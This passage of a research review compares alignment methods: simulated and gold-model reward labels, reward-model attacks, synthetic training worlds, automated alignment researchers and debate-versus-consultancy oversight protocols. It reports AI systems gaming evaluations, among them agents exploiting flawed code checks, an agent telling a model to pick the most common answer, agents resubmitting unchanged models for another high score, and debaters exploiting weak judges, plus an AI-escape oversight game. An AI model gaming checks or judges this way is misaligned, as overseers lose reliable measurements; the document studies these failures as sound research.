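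The simulated raters ranked two pairs of systems in the wrong order. People preferred the starting model to the one trained on 52,000 demonstrations, but the simulated raters disagreed. People also preferred PPO to ChatGPT, by 55.1% to 52.9%, but the simulated raters put ChatGPT far ahead, by 61.4% to 46.8%. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, which probably lowered its score with people, who preferred longer answers. The researchers consider neither mistake serious. The real gaps are small, and the MMRV for the six systems in the table is only 0.012.

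The evidence about training methods is weaker than either correlation suggests. Two of the six systems learned only from demonstrations, so their training didn't use the simulated labels. The other four ranked in the same order in simulation and in real training, which would happen by chance one time in 24. In simulation, PPO led best-of-1,024 by 1.8 points, but each score had a standard error of about that size, so PPO's first place could have been luck.

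The researchers also tested some methods in simulation but not with human raters. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, tied with PPO at 46.8%. Quark and binary reward conditioning scored lowest, and the researchers dropped them because they had done badly in development. That saved money, but the experiment couldn't show whether the simulation had wrongly rejected a good method.

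### Why one good rater was not enough

Dubois and colleagues first simulated human raters with a single GPT-4 prompt. It agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). But training on its labels still led to the wrong conclusion about the training methods.

With human labels, harder optimisation helped only up to a point. After that, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the answers less, which researchers call over-optimisation. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate didn't fall, so best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, although PPO was better with human labels.

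The researchers suspected that the problem was GPT-4's consistency. A single label differed from the majority of three labels from the same source 35% of the time for people, but only 10% of the time for GPT-4. They replaced the single prompt with 13 simulated raters, built from different models, prompts and examples, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. These changes raised the disagreement rate to 43%, and over-optimisation appeared as it had with people. The effect was strongest with both changes, though flipping labels alone also seemed to produce it.

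Random flips can have this effect even though they never change which answer the raters favour. If a rater prefers answer A with probability *p*, flipping a quarter of the labels gives

0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

Label noise that reduces a 90% preference to 70% leaves a 50% preference at 50%. It shrinks win rates towards 50% in the same way, so finished models would keep their order. But a reward model learns less from 10,000 noisy labels than from 10,000 consistent ones, and PPO and best-of-1,024 exploit the reward model's additional errors. The noise can therefore change the ranking of training methods even if the ranking of finished models stays the same.

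Noise in the simulated raters can also make the trained model worse. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge models trained in simulation, without retraining them on human labels. The PPO model trained with the 13 noisy raters won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the starting model's 44%. The PPO model trained with the single GPT-4 rater won 50%, and the one trained with human labels won 55%. The noisy simulation therefore produced a worse model than the consistent one, even though it was better for choosing a method.

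The researchers used only simple, single-turn instructions, one small base model and a small group of crowdworkers. The human and simulated raters both favoured long answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570. This shared preference makes the two rankings agree more, whether or not longer answers are better. The simulation also relied on raters much more capable than the model being trained. Dubois and colleagues point out that developers of the most advanced models have no such rater.

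### A fixed model as the truth

The design for experiments with a gold reward model comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used it as follows:

1. They chose a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and had it label pairs of answers.
2. They trained a proxy, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, on these labels.
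3. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy (here, a language model that writes answers) to get high scores from the proxy.
4. They scored the policy's answers with the gold model as training went on.

In the second step, the proxy learns by minimising

−ln σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

where R is the proxy's score, x the instruction, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the proxy scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The policy trains only against the proxy, so when the proxy's score rises and the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

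Methods can rank differently depending on when such an experiment stops. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-*n*, which returns the highest-scoring of *n* sampled answers. They prove that as *n* grows, the expected true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. It often rises and then falls.

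Suppose *u* is an answer's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. With proxy A, an answer's true quality is *u* − 0.5*u*⁵⁰, so A is an excellent guide except among its very highest-scoring answers. With proxy B, true quality is 0.24 + 0.5*u*, so B is a weaker guide but has no such flaw. Under best-of-*n*, the average of *u*ᵏ is *n*/(*n* + *k*), which gives these expected qualities:

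| Answers sampled | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 1,024 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

A researcher who stops at 11 samples would choose A, even though B is the better choice for a developer who uses 1,024. A simulation should therefore optimise at least as hard as the real training will. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best stopping point from examples with both proxy and true scores. Such examples are easy to get when a gold model supplies the true scores, but on a real system somebody has to collect them.

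Gold models leave out some features of real feedback, including its inconsistency. A fixed model gives the same pair of responses the same label every time unless the designer adds noise. In AlpacaFarm, the wrong training method ranked first when the simulated labels had too little noise.

The experiment also can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. If both overrate a confident tone, the policy learns to sound confident and its gold score rises, even though people would find its answers worse. Bukharin and colleagues found serious errors in their 70-billion-parameter gold model when they searched, in a separate experiment, for bad answers that leading reward models overrate. It gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on it.

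### A remedy tried with synthetic and real labels

Bukharin and colleagues used such attacks to build a remedy called Adv-RM. They train a model to write answers that the reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. They add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, retrain the reward model, and repeat the process once. The procedure takes three times as much computing as ordinary training.

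Researchers compared Adv-RM with ordinary training, with two ways of combining several reward models, and with RRM, which adds comparisons against answers to unrelated prompts. In the synthetic experiment, Adv-RM did at least as well as every alternative. Its peak gold score was only slightly higher, and most of the benefit came from a smaller decline after the peak. When the researchers trained on real preference data, Adv-RM again gave the most stable training, and its policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. RRM was the strongest competitor.

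So the method that won with synthetic labels also won with real ones. But both experiments used the same family of prompts and the same 8-billion-parameter model, so they differed mainly in who supplied the labels. Two language models (Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1) and the reward model that had served as gold judged the policies trained on real data, with no human judges.

The attack experiments show that the choice of judge can change a ranking. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM's attacks with two weaker ones on three reward models. One of the weaker attacks, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The other trains a policy far past the point where its answers are best. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each language-model judge counted as successful.

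| Reward model attacked | Judge | TextFooler | Over-optimised policy | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | DeepSeek-R1 | 56 | 32 | 99 |
| | Llama 405B | 2 | 14 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 7 | 71 |
| | Llama 405B | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 23 | 76 |
| | Llama 405B | 2 | 19 | 82 |

Adv-RM comes first in every row, but switching judges reverses the order of the other two methods on all three reward models, though for Llama-Nemotron, Llama 405B's 2-point gap is within the margin of error. Llama 405B accepted only 24% of the Adv-RM attacks on the gold model as successful, while people accepted 83%. This may be partly because the rule was stricter for language models, which had to give the same verdict with the answers in both orders. Even so, Llama 405B might rate a policy that had learned to write such answers as fine.

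### Training in generated worlds

In 2026, several teams generated synthetic worlds with hidden rules, trained agents in them, and tested the agents on outside benchmarks. If an agent scores higher on an outside benchmark after training than before, that shows its skill transfers, but not that the ranking of training methods does. Suppose a model scores 20 on an outside benchmark before training. Method A brings it to 80 in the synthetic world and 30 on the benchmark, while method B brings it to 70 in the synthetic world and 40 on the benchmark. Both methods transfer skill, but the one that scores higher in the synthetic world scores lower on the benchmark.

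Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, start with a mathematical problem, such as how much stock a shop should order, and solve it. A language model then turns the problem into a scenario with a database and tools. The agent doesn't see the demand for each product and has to spend some of its limited turns finding out. Its score is

(u − u₀) / (u\* − u₀)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *u* is the value the agent achieves, u₀ the value from a fixed default strategy and u\* the best possible value. If the default earns 100 and the optimum is 300, an agent that earns 250 scores 0.75.

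The researchers built 3,300 of these environments for a few cents each and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on three types of problem. Its average score across five types rose from 0.204 to 0.815. The model also improved on other tasks. In a 365-day simulation of an online business, its average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844. Its score on a travel-planning test rose from 0.700 to 0.794, and its average over ten tests of tool use rose from 61.25 to 64.08. These results compare the same model before and after one kind of training, so they don't show how different training methods rank.

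When the researchers presented the same problems as complete written questions, the untrained model already scored 0.962, and training raised this only to 0.992. A test in that form would leave almost no room to rank training methods by score, even though the underlying mathematics is identical.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training methods in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. Their agents build machine learning models, so each attempt is normally slow to check. The researchers used 60 real tasks to generate 848 small ones, each with 50 to 200 data points and a hidden rule that determines the labels. For example, the severity in a road damage task might depend on the share of edge pixels in the image, plus some noise. Running an agent's code took 14 seconds on average, compared with 196 on the original tasks.

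They trained some models on the synthetic tasks with reinforcement learning and, for comparison, trained others to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's solutions to the 60 real tasks. The outside tests came from past competitions on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. The researchers also tried several frameworks for organising the agents' attempts. The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. MLE-bench-lite scores are the percentage of competitions with a medal-winning result, and MLE-Dojo scores are based on rank against human competitors.

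| Test and framework | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench-lite, ReAct | 13.6 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| MLE-bench-lite, AIRA | 18.2 | 13.6 | 27.3 |
| MLE-bench-lite, AIDE | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| MLE-Dojo, MLE-Agent | 29.1 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| MLE-Dojo, AIDE | 26.0 | 28.1 | 28.7 |

Reinforcement learning is first or tied for first in every row, but imitation helps in some rows and hurts in others. Because the effect of the training method depends on the framework, there isn't a single real ranking for a synthetic one to match, and a developer would have to choose the framework first. The differences on MLE-bench-lite are also small in absolute terms. It has 22 competitions, so one medal is worth 4.5 points, and the lead of 27.3 over 22.7 is a single medal.

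Zhou and colleagues compared these training methods on the outside tests. To test whether the ranking transfers, we would also need each method's score on synthetic tasks left out of training. They used 64 synthetic tasks to rank four finished models, and the order matched their expectations, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet far ahead of DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. But models from different companies usually differ more than versions of the same model trained in two different ways.

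### Broken worlds and reluctant cheaters

A generated world can also have faults that its designer didn't intend. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, checked 500 websites that language models had generated for training web agents. They found an average of 12.4 defects per site, such as broken links and missing buttons, and an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained on the repaired sites also did better on outside benchmarks.

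Impossible tasks make methods harder to tell apart. If two methods solve 80% and 60% of the feasible tasks, but only 48.6% of all tasks are feasible, their overall scores are 39% and 29%. That halves the gap, so researchers need roughly four times as many trials to detect it. The ranking may also change if one method handles unavoidable failures worse.

Some environments fail because the model doesn't show the behaviour they were built to study. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems whose automatic checks contain deliberate flaws of 26 kinds. The researchers wanted to compare ways of preventing models from learning to exploit such flaws, but models from the Qwen 3 family learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

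The researchers then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) both found about 35% of the exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Even a perfect remedy could lower Qwen's rate by less than 5 percentage points, so good and mediocre remedies would look alike. EleutherAI therefore switched to GPT-OSS. Testing whether the best remedy for GPT-OSS is also the best for another model family would require a second family that cheats often enough.

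### From small models to a production model

Developers want to use small experiments to choose training methods for much larger models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built AI agents that search for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked with two small Qwen models, and the company then took the best method further. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it performs as well as it would with correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached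 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work.

These results came from a dataset of chat tasks. On new datasets, the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where it scored about double the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The two methods kept their order on both datasets, but in coding the human baseline outperformed the second-best method.

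Anthropic then applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The company notes that it tried only one method and used a simple way of scoring, so it could have missed a small benefit. It also says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with. In mathematics, for instance, one agent noticed the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic disqualified that entry, but such an intensive search can also find methods that break no rules and have an advantage only in the small experiment.

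Anthropic recommended testing on several datasets during the search. Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a study that did this for ten kinds of undesired behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce each behaviour in a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

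For each behaviour, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so it ranks below one that closes 50% on all three. This prevents agents from winning by exploiting a single benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the results didn't generalise.

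For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each behaviour and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement held in the larger models, and also in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that pressures a model over several turns of conversation. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, though Chen and colleagues caution that the humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

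As in the search for reward rules, the top score is probably too high, here because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of ten scores for the same model will average 1.5 standard deviations above its true score. The hidden benchmark and Petri guard against this problem because the agents never optimised for them.

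The later study used several benchmarks, but it also made a smaller jump than the study with Claude Sonnet 4, going from one open model to another at most 4.7 times its size, without a company's production training system. We therefore can't tell from these two studies whether the additional benchmarks or the smaller jump solved the problem seen with Claude Sonnet 4.

The later study also shows mainly that the winners still beat no treatment on larger models, not that they are still the best methods there. Petri results did tend to improve as benchmark scores rose, so the benchmarks were at least a rough guide to which methods were better. But when the researchers made agents look for more unusual methods, the new methods matched or beat those from the ordinary search on the benchmarks, while their Petri results were much better for power seeking and worse for flattery. So for flattery, the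 benchmark scores didn't predict which method would do better in conversation.

Measuring selection regret would require running several methods from each leaderboard, including some from the middle, on the larger models. If training time grows in proportion to model size, training models 4.7 times larger with five methods for each of ten behaviours would take only about 120 GPU hours, plus time for evaluation.

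### Searching on the target itself

Chen and colleagues also avoided the need for transfer by running the search directly on the model they wanted to improve. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri score covering all ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full production training, scores 72%.

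The remedy worked on a production-grade model, but nobody transferred it from a smaller one. Petri also guided the search, so the 65% may be unreliable, like any score that a search has maximised. The researchers did not test whether the improvement lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Direct search works only if each attempt is quick to train and evaluate. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that measuring them reliably may take many long runs. Developers could then make only a few attempts on the target, and would again need quicker experiments to decide which methods to try first.

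## Do oversight protocols keep their ranking from one kind of task to another?

A developer choosing between debate, consultancy and direct answering (where the judge decides alone) has to rely on experiments that put the judge at an artificial disadvantage. Experimenters have hidden a text from the judge, withheld a calculator, used a weaker model as the judge, and asked people about subjects they don't know. If one protocol ranked first under every disadvantage, it would probably rank first on real research too, where nobody can say exactly what the judge is missing. If the ranking changes, the developer has to know which experiment resembles the real task.

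### A story the judge cannot read

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) hid a story from the judge, as Khan and colleagues had, but compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, and tested them on 433 questions.

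In single consultancy, the judge hears one consultant, who defends the wrong answer half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the ratings. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither sees what the other wrote. In debate, the two sides can reply to each other.

| Protocol | What it adds to the row above | Judge accuracy |
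|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Replies, and training against an opponent | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for 7 points of debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy, and it doesn't require a debate. The size of the lead therefore depends mostly on which form of consultancy debate is compared with. Replies probably explain little of the other 2 points, because judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply.

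### Nine tasks and four judges

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, varies the judge's disadvantage across nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters have an article that the judge can't read. Five are closed-book tasks on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, so its only possible disadvantage is being worse at using that information. The last task has questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants.

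Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. Against direct answering, the result depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Hidden article | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Direct answering better |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Direct answering better |

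The DeepMind researchers consider the two middle rows the most informative for closed-book tasks. Gemma was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no disadvantage relative to the debaters. The middle rows suggest that debate has little or no advantage over direct answering. On the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly, and consultancy was significantly worse than both.

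Debate's lead over consultancy carried over from tasks with hidden articles to closed-book questions, but its lead over direct answering mostly did not. Debate may have beaten consultancy only because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time in every task.

### When the adviser chooses the answer

The DeepMind researchers also let the stronger model argue for the answer it believes. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, one debater chooses and the other has to oppose it. Judges were now more accurate under consultancy than under debate on the tasks with hidden articles, and about equally accurate under both on the other tasks.

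This doesn't make open consultancy the safer protocol. Judges found consultants equally convincing whether they had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, judges accepted right choices somewhat less often but caught far more of the wrong ones. The ranking therefore depends on how often the stronger model is right. Suppose judges reach the following accuracies (the figures are invented):

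| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model chose correctly | 95% | 85% |
| Stronger model chose wrongly | 20% | 50% |
| Average if it is right 90% of the time | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| Average if it is right 60% of the time | 65% | 71% |

The protocols tie when the model is right 75% of the time. A developer who tested them on questions that the model usually gets right would choose consultancy, and might then use it on harder questions where debate is better.

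### Why hiding a text is a special case

Every judge in the DeepMind experiment did best when it could read the article. The judges were already able to answer the questions with the article in front of them, and debate gave back part of the information that the designers had removed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that when people judge consultancies about hidden texts, many of their errors arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the missing passage, and software can confirm that the quotation is genuine.

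When a judge lacks ability rather than information, there is no missing passage for a debater to quote. A quotation can settle whether the butler left the house before the murder. But if a debater claims that a proof wrongly swaps a limit and an integral, a judge who doesn't know when this is allowed learns only that the debaters disagree. Arnesen and colleagues similarly warn about their own results that hiding a text may be a poor stand-in for gaps in reasoning.

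Even when a text settles the facts, a judge needs some ability to decide which facts to check. In an experiment with three invented continents, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about politics and history. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of the continents but could ask another model, a limited number of times, whether the descriptions supported a particular claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

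| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

A little checking made both judges worse. The stronger judge was misled mainly by wrong answers from the model it consulted. For example, it asked whether the text said that one side had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the model simply answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. The weaker judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument. The 20-question result covers only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others, so it is weak evidence that enough checking removes the problem.

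### A calculator instead of a text

Sudhir and colleagues, who gave a calculator to some of the debaters but not to the judge, used 100 school mathematics questions. They call their honesty score the agent score difference:

ASD = ln p_T − ln p_F

where p_T is the judge's probability for the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p_F is the judge's probability for the false answer after an agent has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. For their results, the researchers used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F). Halving a published score therefore gives the average gap between the two probabilities.

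| Protocol | Score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| No help | 1.24 | 62 |
| One-sided argument | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

Unlike in consultancy, the judge of a one-sided argument can't ask questions. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the consultant made their judge, GPT-4o mini, easier to manipulate.

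Consultancy beat no help in the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, but here it does much worse than no help. A judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess, so even an unreliable adviser may be useful. But GPT-4o mini can solve many school mathematics problems alone, and a bad adviser can then do more harm than good. The new score alone doesn't explain the reversal, because consultancy also came last on a second measure, based on the accuracy of the judge's beliefs. However, the two experiments also used different models, and this one was small, so the type of disadvantage the judge faces may not fully explain the reversal.

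### Code and logic puzzles

The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed consultancy's handicap. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the judge decides whether it is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution. In debate, a critic also examines the solution and may agree or disagree.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 score for each kind of verdict is the harmonic mean of the share of those verdicts that are right and the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it never catches a wrong solution.

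The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
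| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate did not help in the last two pairings, although they used the same programming problems as the first. So a protocol's advantage can disappear when only the models change. The judge's prompt also matters. With a simpler one, consultancy improved and the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

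Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic claims. A simple model shows how these conditions combine. Suppose the judge alone is right with probability *j*, the critic is right with probability *k*, and the judge adopts the critic's verdict in a share *v* of cases, regardless of who is right. The judge's accuracy is then

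(1 − v)j + vk = j + v(k − j)

With *j* = 0.70 and *k* = 0.85, a judge who always adopts the critic's verdict gains 15 points, and one who adopts it a fifth of the time gains 3. If *k* equals *j*, the judge gains nothing, however often they adopt the verdict.

In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of it, as if *v* were close to 1. In the two failed pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge or slightly worse, so the model predicts almost no gain even from a diligent judge. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show how much checking matters by itself. A judge who copied the critic would also have *v* = 1. Copying works with an honest critic, but training could teach a critic to exploit a judge who never checks.

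Judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time with or without the later rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers, and Sudhir and colleagues also found no significant benefit from more rounds. This finding has carried over from hidden texts to mathematics, code and logic more consistently than the full ranking of protocols has. It may not hold for harder problems, though, because the theory behind debate predicts that long exchanges help only on those.

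### When the judge cannot decide at all

Resolving a disagreement may work better than judging it when the judge is too weak to tell which debater is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a protocol in which two consultants try to settle their differences before the judge decides. It proves that this protocol beats competitive debate when the judge is weak compared with the consultants and the consultants' confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

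For example, suppose the consultants agree on 80% of questions and are right on 80% of those. The judge decides the other 20% and is right with probability *q*, which is also the judge's accuracy in an ordinary debate. The accuracy of collaboration is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2*q*. With a judge who can only guess (*q* = 0.5), collaboration reaches 74% and debate 50%. With *q* = 0.9, collaboration reaches 82% and debate 90%. The ranking reverses at *q* = 0.8. This assumes that the consultants want to find the truth; if they agreed to deceive the judge, no opponent would object.

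### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and models about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, without hiding any text. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5.

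| Judge and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), but in most of the settings with model judges, debate did not bring a gain comparable to the one for people. Models that start at 85% also have less room to improve, and they are closer in ability to the debaters. In the story experiment, people and models had ranked the protocols in the same order, so model judges seemed able to replace people at lower cost. These results suggest that replacing people with models is less safe when the judge's disadvantage is a lack of expertise.

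The human comparison is also less certain than it appears in the table. The two groups started 10 points apart, and the debate group finished 9 points ahead. The published percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so the standard error of the final gap would be almost 8 points. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) provides some independent support. When people judged claims about COVID-19, debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

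### Scores from different games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set overseers against stronger opponents in four games to study how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. A judge listens to a debate, five villagers look for a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, an inspector searches a program for a deliberate flaw, and a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise.

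Each model received a chess-style Elo rating for each role. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The researchers then estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability, measured by ratings from the public website Chatbot Arena. They also considered chains of overseers, in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one and every step has to succeed. For an opponent rated 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated the chance of successful oversight at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for flawed code and 9.4% for the escape exercise.

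These figures rank four different games, so they don't show that debate is the best protocol, and a developer who needs to inspect code can't replace the task with a quiz. The debate game also follows the DeepMind design, in which the judge picks between two answers and can be right half the time by guessing. How performance changes with ability is more useful. On questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at winning. Engels and colleagues found similar trends for story and logic questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stronger judges did hardly any better.

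### Training the debaters

Most of these experiments only prompt models to debate. If developers use a protocol for training, the models will learn whatever wins under it, which could change the ranking. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, training made both debaters and consultants more persuasive, but only the debaters' training made the judge more accurate, by 4 points. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

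The researchers also tested whether these skills worked on a second judge, GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with. Prompting models without training them would not reveal this difference between the protocols.

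However, facing an opponent doesn't remove a debater's incentive to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate. The prover broke claims about a story into sub-claims, the estimator assigned probabilities, and a stronger model checked the final sub-claims. Neither side clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. Many of the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

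Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's theoretical incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning. But most of their results come from a model with only 1 billion parameters, and the prover hardly changed during training. Results from models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were similarly erratic. They describe plans to compare the protocol with ordinary debate and a single model, but report results only for trained and untrained versions of their own system. The experiment therefore shows that a protocol with a strong proof can be hard to train, but not how it ranks against the alternatives.

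### The results side by side

The table leaves out the four games and the prover-estimator experiment, which didn't compare protocols on the same task.

| Task | What the judge lacked | Protocols compared | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | The story | Debate, three kinds of consultancy | Debate |
| Questions about articles | The article | Debate, consultancy, direct answering | Debate, for three of four judges |
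| The same, adviser chooses its answer | The article | Open debate, open consultancy | Open consultancy |
| Closed-book questions | Ability | Debate, consultancy, direct answering | Debate over consultancy; mixed against direct answering |
| School mathematics | Ability, and sometimes a calculator | Debate, consultancy, one-sided argument, no help | Debate |
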